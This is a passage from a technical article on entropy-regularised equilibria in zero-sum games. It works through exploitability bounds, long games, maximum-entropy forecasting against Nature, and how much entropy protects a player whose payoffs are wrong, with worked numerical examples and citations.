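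At τ = 0.2, however, the row player gambles 73% of the time in the regularised equilibrium. The column player spreads most of its probability over the other 999 columns and picks the dangerous one only 20% of the time. Gambling is a good bet against that opponent, and the row player averages 0.15 per game, more than the game's value, but it averages −0.73 against a best-responding opponent. The row player's own entropy bonus is at most 0.14 here, so most of the loss comes from assuming that the opponent is also random.

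Results between two regularised players can therefore hide a serious weakness. The two-by-two game is a milder example. At τ = 1, the row player earns 0.196 against its regularised opponent, almost the game's full value of 0.2, but can guarantee only 0.023.

### Games with a continuum of actions

In some games, players choose from infinitely many actions, such as any point on a line or any angle. *On the Convergence of Min-Max Langevin Dynamics and Algorithm* (2024) extends the regularised equilibrium to these games. Each player's strategy is a probability density proportional to exp(payoff/τ).

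The argument for finite games fails when there are infinitely many actions, because ln m is infinite and differential entropy replaces Shannon entropy as the measure of randomness, as in *An Exponentially Converging Particle Method for the Mixed Nash Equilibrium* (2022). Differential entropy falls to minus infinity as a distribution concentrates on a single point, so a best response that always picks one point would carry an infinite penalty. Comparing it with the regularised strategy then gives no useful bound.

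Suppose that near the best point in a d-dimensional space, the payoff falls in proportion to the distance raised to a power α. The average loss is then dτ/α, whatever the constant of proportionality. A larger constant makes the payoff fall faster but also concentrates the density closer to the best point, and the two effects cancel exactly. For a smooth, rounded peak, α is 2, so the loss is τ/2 per dimension.

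Nguyen and colleagues prove bounds of this form for two-player games, where d_x and d_y are the dimensions of the players' action spaces.

| Payoffs | Gap at temperature τ |
|---|---|
| Finite game, m × n | of order τ(ln m + ln n) in the worst case |
| Continuous, with roughness exponent α (Hölder-continuous) | worst case at least of order τ(d_x + d_y)/α, and at most that times ln(L/τ) |
| Smooth, with the equilibrium on isolated, well-curved points | τ(d_x + d_y)/2, plus terms of order τ² |

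In the middle row, L measures how fast the payoffs can change. One would get the logarithm ln(L/τ) by dividing the space into cells so small that the payoff barely changes within each, then applying the finite bound to the cells. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the worst case includes this logarithm.

The last row holds for every individual game of its kind, in contrast to the finite case. A smooth payoff always has almost equally good actions next to the best one, so the player's loss from randomising remains proportional to τ. But the loss is easy to predict, because the number of dimensions replaces the logarithm of the number of actions.

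### How far the equilibrium is from uniform

The examples so far had only one good action among a thousand, but a variant of hide-and-seek can have more. A hider has 1,000 places, of which k are good. The seeker searches one of the good places and wins 1 if the hider is there. The hider is safe from the seeker in the other places, but they are so unpleasant that hiding in one gives a payoff 1 lower than a good place does on average. In equilibrium the hider chooses each of the k good places with equal probability.

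The regularised hider also treats the good places equally, but it sometimes picks a bad one. The loss is

loss = (1000 − k) / (k·exp(1/τ) + 1000 − k)

At τ = 0.2, this is 0.87 if there is one good place, 0.40 if there are 10, 0.06 if there are 100 and less than 0.01 if there are 500. The total number of actions is the same each time, and only the share of them that the equilibrium uses changes.

The KL divergence of the equilibrium from the uniform distribution is ln(1000/k) here. When k is much smaller than 1000, the player loses more than half the stake once the temperature exceeds roughly the stake divided by this divergence. The player therefore loses almost the whole stake when most actions are bad, the equilibrium avoids nearly all of them, and the temperature is well above that threshold.

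If any of these conditions fails, the loss is smaller. At low temperatures the player rarely chooses bad actions. If half of the actions are good, even a uniform player loses only half of the stake. The two-by-two game is similarly favourable, because its equilibrium is only 0.02 nats from uniform for each player.

### Long games in which one mistake loses

*Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex* (2025) gives a lower bound of exp(−R/τ)/m on the probability that a softmax strategy puts on any action, where m is the number of actions, τ is the temperature and payoffs vary by at most R. Raising the temperature raises this bound. Many games require a player to avoid blunders for dozens of moves in a row, which gives a softmax player many chances to make a losing move.

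Suppose a player must make T moves against a perfect opponent. Each position has 30 legal moves, of which one is safe and the other 29 lose at once. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. At τ = 0.1, a player who treats each move as if the whole game depended on it makes a mistake with probability

e = 29/(exp(10) + 29) ≈ 0.0013

A player who is 99.87% accurate on each move (e = 0.13%) loses a game of T moves with probability 1 − (1 − e)ᵀ, which is 6% for 50 moves, 12% for 100 and 73% for 1,000.

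This calculation assumes a constant error rate, but in a regularised equilibrium the error rate depends on how the player values the rest of the game. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that in two-player zero-sum games of limited length, such as Othello, its learning algorithm converges to a strategy that chooses each move with probability given by the softmax of the available moves' expected payoffs. The proof works backwards from the end of the game, and the same method solves this example.

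If the expected payoffs include the entropy bonuses from later moves, as they do in R-NaD with a uniform reference, the answer has a simple form:

probability of losing = 29T / (exp(1/τ) + 29T)

This is the same formula as for a single decision with one good action and 29T bad ones. The game can end in one winning way and 29T losing ways, and the entropies of successive decisions add up to the entropy of the final outcome. A game 100 times as long is therefore like a single decision with 100 times as many bad actions.

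If the expected payoffs count only the result of the game, as in the agent quantal response equilibrium, the outcome is much worse.

| Number of moves | Constant error rate | Later bonuses count | Only the result counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| 50 | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.098 |
| 80 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.123 | 0.116 | 1.000 |

The last column rises so steeply because the player allows for its own future mistakes. If it expects to lose 28% of the time even after a correct move, a blunder now raises its chance of losing by 0.72 instead of 1, so it blunders more often. That lowers the value of the preceding position, where the player blunders even more often. The effect is small over the first 50 moves, but by 100 the player has almost no chance of surviving the opening.

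All three calculations agree when the loss is small, and a modest reduction in temperature is enough to keep it small over a longer game. Keeping the probability of losing a 100-move game below 1% requires a temperature of about 0.08, compared with about 0.125 for a single move with the same tolerance. The required temperature falls only with the logarithm of the game's length.

In other long games, play continues after a mistake. If each of T stages has its own stake, the losses add up and can reach T times the loss in one stage. For games with H steps, *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) limits the bonus at each step to the temperature times the logarithm of the number of actions, so the limit on the total grows in proportion to H. *Convex Markov Games* (2024) avoids this factor by measuring entropy over how often a player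 visits each combination of state and action. Its bound contains the logarithm of the number of such combinations and does not depend on the number of steps.

### Starting from a better reference

The factor ln m is the price of using the uniform distribution as the reference. With a penalty τ KL(x ‖ r) for some other reference policy r, the proof at the start of this section limits the row player's gain from switching to action b to

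τ KL(b ‖ r) = τ ln(1/r_b)

where r_b is the probability that the reference gives to b. A uniform reference gives τ ln m again. With any other reference, the number of actions matters only through the probability of the best one.

In the game with one good action among 1,000, a player with a uniform reference loses 0.87 at τ = 0.2. If the reference gives the good action a probability of 0.1, the loss falls to 0.06, and at 0.5 it is below 0.01. If the reference gives the good action a probability of only one in a million, the loss rises above 0.999.

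Some programs already have a good strategy to use as a reference. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, study programs that begin with a trained strategy, called a blueprint, and continue to learn during play. They prove that if the blueprint serves as a fixed reference, the new strategies satisfy

gap ≤ ε + ‖R‖ √(4ε/η)

Here η is the weight on the KL penalty (the same quantity as the temperature τ), ε is the gap of the reference pair, and ‖R‖ is the largest absolute payoff in the game.

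The proof has three steps.

1. At the new equilibrium, each player moves away from the reference only if the extra payoff is worth the penalty. Adding the two players' conditions shows that η[KL(x ‖ r) + KL(y ‖ r′)] is at most what the new strategies gain against the reference pair, which cannot be more than ε.
2. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on how far the probabilities themselves can move. The absolute differences between two distributions add up to at most √(2 KL).
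3. Moving a player's probabilities by a total of s changes any expected payoff by at most ‖R‖s. Adding the two players' changes to the original gap ε gives the result.

If the reference is an exact Nash equilibrium, ε and the bound are both zero at any temperature. A high temperature is then harmless, because it keeps the player at the equilibrium. With a uniform reference, the bound of τ(ln m + ln n) shrinks as regularisation decreases, whereas here the bound falls towards ε as regularisation increases. At very low temperatures the square root makes this bound too large to be useful, but the limit of τ ln(1/r_b) for each player still applies.

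Because of the square root, the theorem's bound is small only when the reference's gap is very small. With payoffs of at most 1 and η = 0.2, a reference gap of 0.0001 gives a bound of about 0.045, and a gap of 0.02 gives 0.65. The actual gap can be far smaller than the bound. In matching pennies, suppose one player's reference plays heads with probability 0.51 and the other's is even, so that ε = 0.02. At η = 0.2, the new equilibrium has a gap of only about 0.005, which is smaller than the reference's.

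The theorem applies when the players solve the whole game again, using either a matrix game's mixed strategies or probabilities of whole sequences of moves. Kubicek and colleagues point out that if a program solves only the current part of a game again, the guarantee covers only that part. The new strategy can make the player more exploitable in the full game than the formula allows, because the opponent may have reached the current position by a different route than the blueprint predicted.

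## When is the maximum-entropy choice exactly the worst-case optimum?

The maximum-entropy choice is exactly the worst-case optimum in forecasting problems, where the most random distribution that fits the known facts has the smallest worst-case loss, and in games with interchangeable actions, such as rock-paper-scissors. Elsewhere, an entropy-regularised strategy usually does worse than the worst-case optimum against a best-responding opponent.

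### A forecaster against Nature

Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities q to the possible outcomes of an event and incurs a log loss of −ln q(x) when outcome x occurs. The loss is 0.69 if the forecaster gave that outcome a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the probability was 1%. The forecaster knows only that the true distribution p belongs to some set Γ.

Grünwald and Dawid's *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (2004) treats this as a zero-sum game against Nature, an imaginary opponent who can choose any p in Γ and tries to make the loss large. Topsøe's *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques* (1979) had already solved it as a coding problem, in which an observer picks a code for reporting outcomes and the loss is the average codeword length. An efficient code gives an outcome of probability q a codeword of about log₂(1/q) binary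 digits, so the two games differ only in their units.

The expected loss splits into two parts:

−Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

A forecaster who knew p would choose q = p and have expected loss H(p). If Nature has to move first, its best choice is therefore the maximum-entropy distribution p* in Γ, which gives the forecaster an expected loss of H(p*).

It remains to show that the forecaster can hold the loss to the same amount when Nature moves second. Let the forecaster choose q = p*, take any other p in Γ, and mix a small share ε of p into p*. If Γ is convex, the mixture is also in Γ, so its entropy cannot be higher than H(p*). For small ε that entropy is approximately

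H(p*) + ε [ −Σᵢ pᵢ ln p*ᵢ − H(p*) ]

so the bracket cannot be positive. The first term in the bracket is the expected loss of the forecast p* when the truth is p, and it is therefore at most H(p*). The maximum-entropy distribution is Nature's best choice and also the forecaster's.

No other forecast q, inside or outside Γ, has as low a worst-case expected loss as p*. Nature can respond to q with p*, which makes the forecaster's expected loss H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ q), as Topsøe also showed.

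### The die with a mean of 4.5

The standard example comes from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who in 1957 proposed choosing the distribution of highest entropy as a general rule for reasoning from incomplete information. *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics* (2014) traces the example to lectures he gave in 1962. Someone throws a die many times and reports only that the average was 4.5, whereas a fair die would average 3.5. What probabilities should we give to the six faces?

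The maximum-entropy distribution gives face k probability exp(βk)/Z, and β = 0.371 produces the right mean. *Maximum Entropy*, a set of lecture slides from the Dutch research institute CWI, lists the resulting probabilities.

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |
| Log loss if it comes up | 2.91 | 2.54 | 2.17 | 1.80 | 1.43 | 1.06 |

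The losses fall in equal steps of 0.371, because the logarithm undoes the exponential:

loss(k) = 3.283 − 0.371k

The expected loss therefore depends only on the mean of the true distribution, and it is 1.614 whenever that mean is 4.5. If the die shows 4 and 5 half the time each, the loss is (1.80 + 1.43)/2 = 1.61. If it shows 1 with probability 0.3 and 6 with probability 0.7, the loss is 0.3 × 2.91 + 0.7 × 1.06 = 1.61. A uniform forecast also has a constant loss, but it is higher, at ln 6 = 1.792.

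The theorem limits the loss when the maximum-entropy distribution is wrong, but it does not make that distribution a good estimate of the true one. CWI's slides note that the die could really show only 4s and 5s, and call the maximum-entropy answer a "rather wild guess". *Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2016) uses the same reasoning to defend worst-case choices when nobody believes that Nature is hostile, because the expected loss stays below a known figure, while any other choice could lose more.

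The formula for the die is also the softmax from the analysis of entropy bonuses, with a payoff of k for option k and a temperature of 1/0.371 ≈ 2.7. In general, a softmax player's strategy has the highest entropy of all strategies with the same expected payoff against the current opponent. The forecasting theorem therefore helps someone predict such a player from the average payoff alone, but it does not limit what a new opponent could win from the player.

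### What the theorem needs

The maximum-entropy choice may not be the worst-case optimum if the set of possible distributions isn't convex. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.2 or 0.9. The maximum-entropy choice is 0.2, with an entropy of 0.50 nats, but forecasting 0.2 gives an expected log loss of 1.47 if the true probability is 0.9. The best worst-case forecast is 0.5, which is outside the set and has an expected loss of 0.69 in both cases. A mean constraint never causes this problem, because a mixture of two distributions with mean 4.5 also has mean 4.5.

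The maximum-entropy choice can be the worst-case optimum without having equal loss against every distribution. If we know only that the die's mean is at least 4.5, the maximum-entropy distribution is the same as before and is still the best worst-case forecast. Its loss is 1.614 at a mean of 4.5 and falls to 1.43 at a mean of 5.

Topsøe's proof requires only that Γ is convex and that the entropies of its distributions have a finite upper limit. With infinitely many possible outcomes, Γ may contain no distribution that reaches this limit. The forecaster then still has a single best forecast, but Nature has no best choice.

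The true distribution must also be in Γ. If the die's mean is below about 4.02, the forecast designed for a mean of 4.5 does worse than a uniform one. On a fair die, its expected log loss is 1.98 nats, compared with 1.79 for the uniform forecast.

Γ can be harder to define than it looks, as an example from van Ommen and colleagues shows. Someone throws a fair die and tells us either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. If we hear the first message, the maximum-entropy forecast gives each of the four remaining faces 1/4, but the worst-case optimum gives 1/3 each to 1 and 2, and 1/6 each to 3 and 4. A result of 1 or 2 always produces this message, whereas a 3 or a 4 could have produced the other one. We don't know how the speaker chooses between the messages, so Γ has to contain joint distributions over results and messages. Averaged over throws, the worst-case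 optimum has a log loss of 1.33 however the speaker chooses, compared with 1.39 for the even split.

### Other losses have other entropies

Log loss is one penalty among many. *Why maximize entropy?* (Doyle, 1982), which describes the forecasting game as a bet with God, asks whether the rules were rigged to give the desired answer. Doyle's defence, which came from Roger Rosenkrantz, is that the logarithm is roughly the only rule under which a forecaster who knows the true distribution always does best by reporting it. This holds if the payment depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The Brier score also rewards honest reporting, but it uses the whole forecast, adding up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the result (1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others).

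Grünwald and Dawid's main contribution is to extend the theorem to such losses. For any loss function L, they define the generalised entropy of p as the smallest expected loss available to someone who knows p:

H_L(p) = minₐ Σᵢ pᵢ L(i, a)

where a is the forecast or action. For log loss this is Shannon entropy, and for the Brier score it is 1 − Σ pᵢ². Under zero–one loss, a player guesses the outcome and pays 1 for a wrong guess, and the entropy is 1 minus the largest probability. If the player has to name a number and pays the squared error, it is the variance.

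If there are finitely many outcomes, the loss is bounded and Γ is closed and convex, Nature's best choice is the distribution in Γ that maximises H_L. If the player also has finitely many actions and can randomise among them, some best reply to that distribution minimises the worst-case loss. Theorems of this kind hold for both the Brier score and zero–one loss, but the maximum is different for each.

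Ellerman (2021), in *Introduction to Logical Entropy and Its Relationship to Shannon Entropy*, proves that the Brier maximum is the closest to uniform in Euclidean distance, while the Shannon maximum is the closest in KL divergence. For Jaynes's die, the Brier maximum's probabilities rise linearly from 0.024 for face 1 to 0.310 for face 6. The table gives the worst loss of several forecasts over all distributions with mean 4.5. For zero–one loss, the player draws a guess from the forecast.

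| Forecast | Log loss | Brier score | Zero–one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.792 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Shannon maximum | **1.614** | 0.823 | 0.797 |
| Brier maximum | 1.942 | **0.776** | 0.776 |
| (0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) | infinite | 0.800 | **0.750** |

Each loss has a different best forecast. Under the Brier score, the forecast that maximises Shannon entropy is barely better than the uniform forecast. Under log loss, the forecast that maximises Brier entropy is worse than uniform, because it gives face 1 too low a probability.

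Under zero–one loss, Nature's best distribution is uniform over faces 3 to 6, with an entropy of 0.75. Every guess from 3 to 6 is equally good against it, so maximising the entropy does not determine how the player should mix them. A player who draws guesses from that same distribution can have an expected loss of 0.844, because the die might show 2 with probability 0.375 and 6 otherwise. Guessing uniformly over all six faces has a lower worst-case loss. The same happens in Grünwald and Dawid's coin example, where every way of guessing is a best reply to a fair coin, but only an even split minimises the worst-case loss over all coins.

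They also decline to recommend the maximum-entropy principle. They note that worst-case reasoning has its own problems and that maximum entropy can conflict with the ordinary rules for updating probabilities on new evidence. Changing the loss function does not remove that conflict.

### Games with interchangeable actions

Guessing a coin under zero–one loss is matching pennies with different stakes, and its solution is uniform because heads and tails are interchangeable. For the same reason, uniform play is optimal for a player in any finite zero-sum game where relabelling the actions can turn each of that player's actions into any other without changing the payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors, the relabelling replaces rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock, for both players at once.

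Applying every such relabelling to any equilibrium strategy gives a set of equilibrium strategies. Their average is also an equilibrium strategy, because equilibrium strategies form a convex set. This average gives every action the same probability, so uniform play is an equilibrium strategy, even if the game has others.

The row and column averages of the payoff table give another simple test, which does not require symmetry. Uniform play by the row player guarantees the smallest column average, while uniform play by the column player concedes at most the largest row average. The average of the whole table lies between the two, so both players' uniform strategies are in equilibrium exactly when all the row averages are equal and all the column averages are equal. In such a game, every action earns the same against a uniform opponent, so the softmax response is uniform at every temperature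 and an entropy bonus does not lower the guaranteed payoff.

Now change one payoff in rock-paper-scissors, so that the row player wins 2 instead of 1 when rock beats scissors.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The row averages are now 1/3, 0 and 0, so the test fails. In the new equilibrium, the row player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 3/12, 5/12 and 4/12, and the column player with probabilities 4/12, 5/12 and 3/12. The value of the game is 1/12. The row player uses rock less often, although rock has become more valuable, because otherwise the column player would stop choosing scissors. Uniform play guarantees the row player only 0, compared with 1/12 in equilibrium. A column player who plays uniformly can lose 1/3 on average, four times the value of the game.

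A game can also treat the two players identically without having a uniform equilibrium. If a win with rock pays either player 2 instead of 1, the value is still 0, but both players should choose paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. A uniform player then loses an average of 1/3 per game to an opponent who always plays rock. If a win with rock pays 1 + δ, this loss is δ/3, so uniform play is nearly optimal when δ is small but loses 3 per game when a win with rock pays 10.

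### The entropy that belongs to a game

Generalised entropy explains why the two exact cases do not extend to other games. In a matrix game, let the row player take Nature's part, free to choose any distribution x over the rows, and let the column player try to minimise the loss. The generalised entropy of x is then the least that a column player who knows x can pay on average:

H_A(x) = min_y u(x, y)

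H_A is the row player's guaranteed payoff, so the strategy that maximises it is an equilibrium strategy. In the two-by-two game from the earlier sections, H_A is highest at p = 0.4, while Shannon entropy is highest at p = 0.5. In matching pennies, both are highest at p = 0.5.

Every finite zero-sum game has an entropy that a player should maximise, but that entropy depends on the payoffs. Maximising Shannon entropy instead is exactly optimal in the worst case for a forecaster scored by log loss and for a player whose actions are interchangeable. In other games, these theorems give a player no reason to prefer the more random strategy, though it may offer some protection when the payoffs are wrong.

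## Why can entropy protect a player who has the payoffs wrong?

Suppose the row player in the two-by-two game believes that row 1 against column 1 pays 4, when it pays 2. The row player solves the game using the wrong payoff. The column player knows the true payoffs and plays a best response.

If the row player believes the payoff is a, the Nash strategy of the mistaken game puts probability 2/(a + 3) on row 1. For a = 4 this probability is 0.286, and the strategy's exploitability in the true game is 0.34. The row player expects to win at least 0.43 on average but can lose 0.14. Uniform play, which ignores the payoffs, has an exploitability of 0.20. The regularised equilibrium strategy of the mistaken game at τ = 1 puts probability 0.441 on row 1, and its exploitability is 0.08.

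| Believed payoff | Nash: probability of row 1 | Nash: exploitability | τ = 1: probability of row 1 | τ = 1: exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.53 | 0.478 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.444 | 0.09 | 0.497 | 0.19 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.400 | 0 | 0.489 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.20 | 0.466 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.286 | 0.34 | 0.441 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.222 | 0.53 | 0.395 | 0.02 |

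A row player who overestimates this payoff chooses row 1 too rarely, because the equilibrium has to keep the column player indifferent between the columns. The error moves the strategy away from uniform, and the entropy bonus moves it back. Believing the payoff is 1.5 instead moves the strategy towards uniform, so the bonus pushes it further from the true equilibrium. When the belief is correct, the player loses 0.18 by using the bonus, which is almost the whole value of the game.

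At τ = 1, regularisation helps if the believed payoff is below 1 or above about 2.7, and hurts in between. More generally, it helps when the true equilibrium and uniform play lie in the same direction from the mistaken equilibrium, unless the temperature is so high that the strategy overshoots.

### Small errors and large ones

A player with wrong payoffs usually doesn't know which way they are wrong. The next table gives the average exploitability when the row player is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the payoff by a given amount.

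| Size of the error | Nash | τ = 0.3 | τ = 1 | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

In this table, the best temperature rises with the size of the error. Randomness can therefore help even when the errors have no consistent direction. If they are large enough, the Nash strategy of the mistaken game does worse on average than ignoring the payoffs. Statisticians do something similar when they shrink a noisy estimate towards a fixed value, accepting a small bias to reduce the variance.

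The trade depends on whether the fixed value is reasonable. The true equilibrium here is only 0.02 nats from uniform. But in the earlier game with one good action among 1,000, a temperature of 0.2 lost 87% of the stake even with perfect information, and few payoff errors would lose more.

### Whose randomness does the protecting?

In a regularised equilibrium, the row player receives a bonus for its own entropy and also expects the column player to be random. Savas, Ahmadi and colleagues (2019), in *Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Games*, give each player a separate temperature, which makes it possible to tell the two effects apart. If τ₁ is the row player's temperature and τ₂ the column player's, they show that the row player's equilibrium strategy maximises

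τ₁H(x) − τ₂ ln Σⱼ exp(−cⱼ(x)/τ₂)

where cⱼ(x) is the row player's expected payoff when the column player chooses column j. The second term is a smoothed version of the guaranteed payoff minⱼ cⱼ(x), and approaches it as τ₂ falls to zero.

When only the row player has an entropy bonus (τ₁ = 1, τ₂ = 0), a row player who believes the payoff is 4 still chooses row 1 with probability 0.286, exactly as without the bonus. The guaranteed payoff has a sharp peak at that probability and falls at a rate of 2 as the probability rises further. Entropy rises at a rate of only 0.92 there, so the bonus cannot change the strategy until τ₁ exceeds about 2.2.

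With τ₁ = 0 and τ₂ = 1 instead, the probability of row 1 becomes 0.417, and the exploitability falls from 0.34 to 0.03. In this game, the protection comes from expecting a random opponent. Adding the row player's own entropy bonus only moves this probability slightly too far, to 0.441.

Expecting a random opponent helps a player who has the payoffs wrong. Suppose the true payoffs in column j differ from the believed ones by an error eⱼ that is the same for every row, and the column player can see the errors. The row player's guarantee is then the smallest of the amounts cⱼ(x) + eⱼ. If the errors are independent and each −eⱼ follows a Gumbel distribution with scale τ₂, the average of this guarantee equals the smoothed guarantee in the formula plus a constant. Maximising the smoothed guarantee therefore maximises the row player's average guaranteed payoff under these errors.

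This also lets us interpret the temperature τ₂ as the scale of the player's payoff errors. A Gumbel error with scale τ₂ has a standard deviation of about 1.28τ₂, so a player that roughly knows the size of its errors could set τ₂ to match. However, the derivation assumes that errors affect whole columns, which real errors rarely do. The mistake about the top-left payoff, for example, affects only one row.

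### An adversary who changes the payoffs

The player's own entropy bonus has a different justification, which involves an imaginary adversary. Hold the opponent's strategy fixed, let gᵢ be the expected payoff of action i, and let u be the uniform distribution over the player's n actions. For any strategy x,

Σᵢ xᵢgᵢ − τ KL(x ‖ u) = min_d { Σᵢ xᵢ(gᵢ + dᵢ) + τ ln[ (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ/τ) ] }

The left side is the player's payoff plus its entropy bonus, minus the constant τ ln n. On the right, the adversary adds dᵢ to the payoff of each action i to make the total as small as possible. The term with the logarithm is a penalty on the adversary for changing the payoffs, and it is zero when the adversary changes nothing.

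The proof takes one step. The logarithm is concave, so

ln[ (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ/τ) ] ≥ Σᵢ xᵢ [ −dᵢ/τ − ln(nxᵢ) ] = −Σᵢ xᵢdᵢ/τ − KL(x ‖ u)

Multiplying by τ and rearranging shows that the right side of the formula is never below the left. The two sides are equal when dᵢ = −τ ln(nxᵢ). The worst-case adversary chooses these dᵢ, which lower the payoffs of the actions the player chooses more often than average and raise the payoffs of the rest. Against a softmax player, this makes all the actions equally good.

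The penalty on the adversary determines which payoff errors entropy protects against. With two actions and τ = 1, an adversary avoiding any penalty can lower one action's payoff by 0.5 only by raising the other's by at least 1.05, and can never lower either payoff by ln 2 (about 0.69) or more. Entropy therefore protects mainly against errors that make some actions look better than they are and others look worse. Lowering all the payoffs equally incurs a large penalty, and it would not affect the player's choice anyway.

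This idea comes from research on a single learning agent. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, asked why reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus works well when it maximises something other than the reward. They proved that this method is equivalent to a game in which an adversary chooses the reward function. They also proved, under an assumption about which behaviour is achievable, that it minimises the expected number of attempts at an unknown task, for some distribution over tasks. The second result does not identify that distribution in advance, so it gives a player little help in deciding whether the result applies to its own problem.

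In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved that an agent with an entropy bonus maximises a lower bound on its worst-case reward under certain disturbances, including some that change how the environment responds to its actions. They call the method simple but say their result does not make it the best robust method available.

### From one player to a game

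McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024), in *Roping in Uncertainty*, extended the connection to games. Suppose the true payoff table is A + E, where A is the table the players believe in and the error E can be any table in a set 𝓡. A cautious row player values each pair of strategies at its worst case:

min over E in 𝓡 of xᵀ(A + E)y = xᵀAy − σ(x, y)

σ(x, y) is the most that an error in the set can lower the row player's average payoff. The same applies to the column player, with its own set of errors. The right side of the equation is an ordinary payoff minus a regulariser, so a pair of strategies is an equilibrium between cautious players exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of the regularised game. McMahan and colleagues prove this for any number of players and extend it to games with several stages.

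The set of possible errors determines the regulariser, and some natural sets give no reason to randomise more. If every payoff can be wrong by up to ε independently, the worst case lowers the player's payoff by exactly ε whatever the players do, so the cautious equilibrium is the same as the Nash equilibrium of the believed game. If instead the sizes of the errors in each column add up to at most ε, the worst case puts the whole error on the row that the player uses most. The regulariser is then ε times the largest of the probabilities xᵢ, which is smallest when the player spreads its probability evenly.

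For Shannon entropy, McMahan and colleagues give each payoff its own interval of possible errors, with a lower end that depends on how often the player uses the action. They print this lower end as τ ln xᵢ, but by their own formula that would penalise entropy, and a bonus needs −τ ln xᵢ. With the sign corrected, the lower end is never negative, so the cautious player assumes its payoffs are higher than it believes, especially for actions it rarely uses. Subtracting τ ln n from every lower end removes this optimism on average, but for any action with a probability below 1/n, the interval still excludes an error of zero.

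The interval also moves whenever the player changes its strategy, so nobody could measure errors of this kind before the player has chosen a strategy. The version with a penalised adversary avoids this problem because its penalty is the same for every strategy.

### Cautious players can be hard to solve for

When both players are cautious, a zero-sum game can stop being zero-sum. Suppose the top-left payoff in the two-by-two game lies between 1 and 2. The row player counts it as 1, and the column player, who has to pay it, counts it as 2. The two players are now using different payoff tables, so their payoffs no longer add up to zero.

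McMahan and colleagues show that this can produce any two-player game. Given any pair of payoff tables, they construct a zero-sum game with uncertain payoffs in which the two worst cases match those tables. Finding an equilibrium between cautious players is therefore at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game. That problem is PPAD-hard, so researchers expect no efficient algorithm for it, whereas linear programming solves an ordinary zero-sum game efficiently. The problem remains hard even if each payoff has its own independent interval. It is also hard in games of only two stages where the payoffs are certain but the players are unsure how their actions lead from one stage to the next.

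This difficulty does not arise when σ(x, y) splits into a part that depends only on the player's own strategy and a part that depends only on the opponent's. The opponent's part, like the opponent's entropy bonus, does not affect a player's choices, so the problem reduces to a zero-sum game in which each player has its own regulariser. If the regularisers are strongly convex and easy to compute, an equilibrium can be found in polynomial time. Entropy meets these conditions, and so do the regularisers that come from some limits on the total size of the errors.

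### What the equivalence does not guarantee

McMahan and colleagues conclude that solutions of regularised games are "provably robust". This is true in the sense of their theorem, which protects against less than one might expect.

In the example with a payoff between 1 and 2, the equilibrium between cautious players is p = 0.4, which makes the column player indifferent between its columns, and q = 0.5, which makes the row player indifferent between its rows. The row player's caution changes the column player's strategy but leaves its own at p = 0.4. If the payoff is really 1, that strategy guarantees only −0.2, whereas p = 0.5 guarantees 0 whether the payoff is 1 or 2. The equilibrium strategy is less safe than p = 0.5 because it relies on the column player being cautious too.

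The duality formula has the same weakness, because it holds the opponent's strategy fixed. In the earlier example, the row player believes the payoff is 4 and alone receives a bonus, at τ = 1. The column player chooses column 1 with probability 0.155 in the equilibrium of this mistaken game. The formula guarantees the row player an expected payoff of at least 0.17 against that strategy, even though the true payoff is 2, and the row player actually gets 0.34. But the row player still plays row 1 with probability 0.286, so a column player who knows the true payoff can switch to column 1 and reduce the row player's expected payoff to −0.14.

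A player who can put a lower limit on each payoff has a simpler method, which is to solve the ordinary zero-sum game made up of those limits. This works because the expected payoff weights each entry in the table by a probability, which is never negative, so the worst case puts every payoff at its lower limit. If the row player believes that the payoff is 4 but thinks it could be as low as 2, this method gives p = 0.4, which guarantees an expected payoff of 0.2 whether the payoff is 4 or 2. An entropy bonus makes more sense for a player who suspects errors but cannot say where they are.

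### Why Nash strategies jump

Payoff errors affect a player's strategy and its guaranteed payoff differently. Suppose the earlier game has a third row with a payoff of 0.2 against either column. If the row player believes this payoff is 0.19, the Nash strategy never plays row 3 and mixes rows 1 and 2 in the usual proportions. If the player believes it is 0.21, the Nash strategy plays only row 3. A change of 0.02 in the row's believed payoff therefore replaces the whole Nash strategy, but in the regularised equilibrium at τ = 1 it raises the probability of row 3 only from 33.0% to 33.4%.

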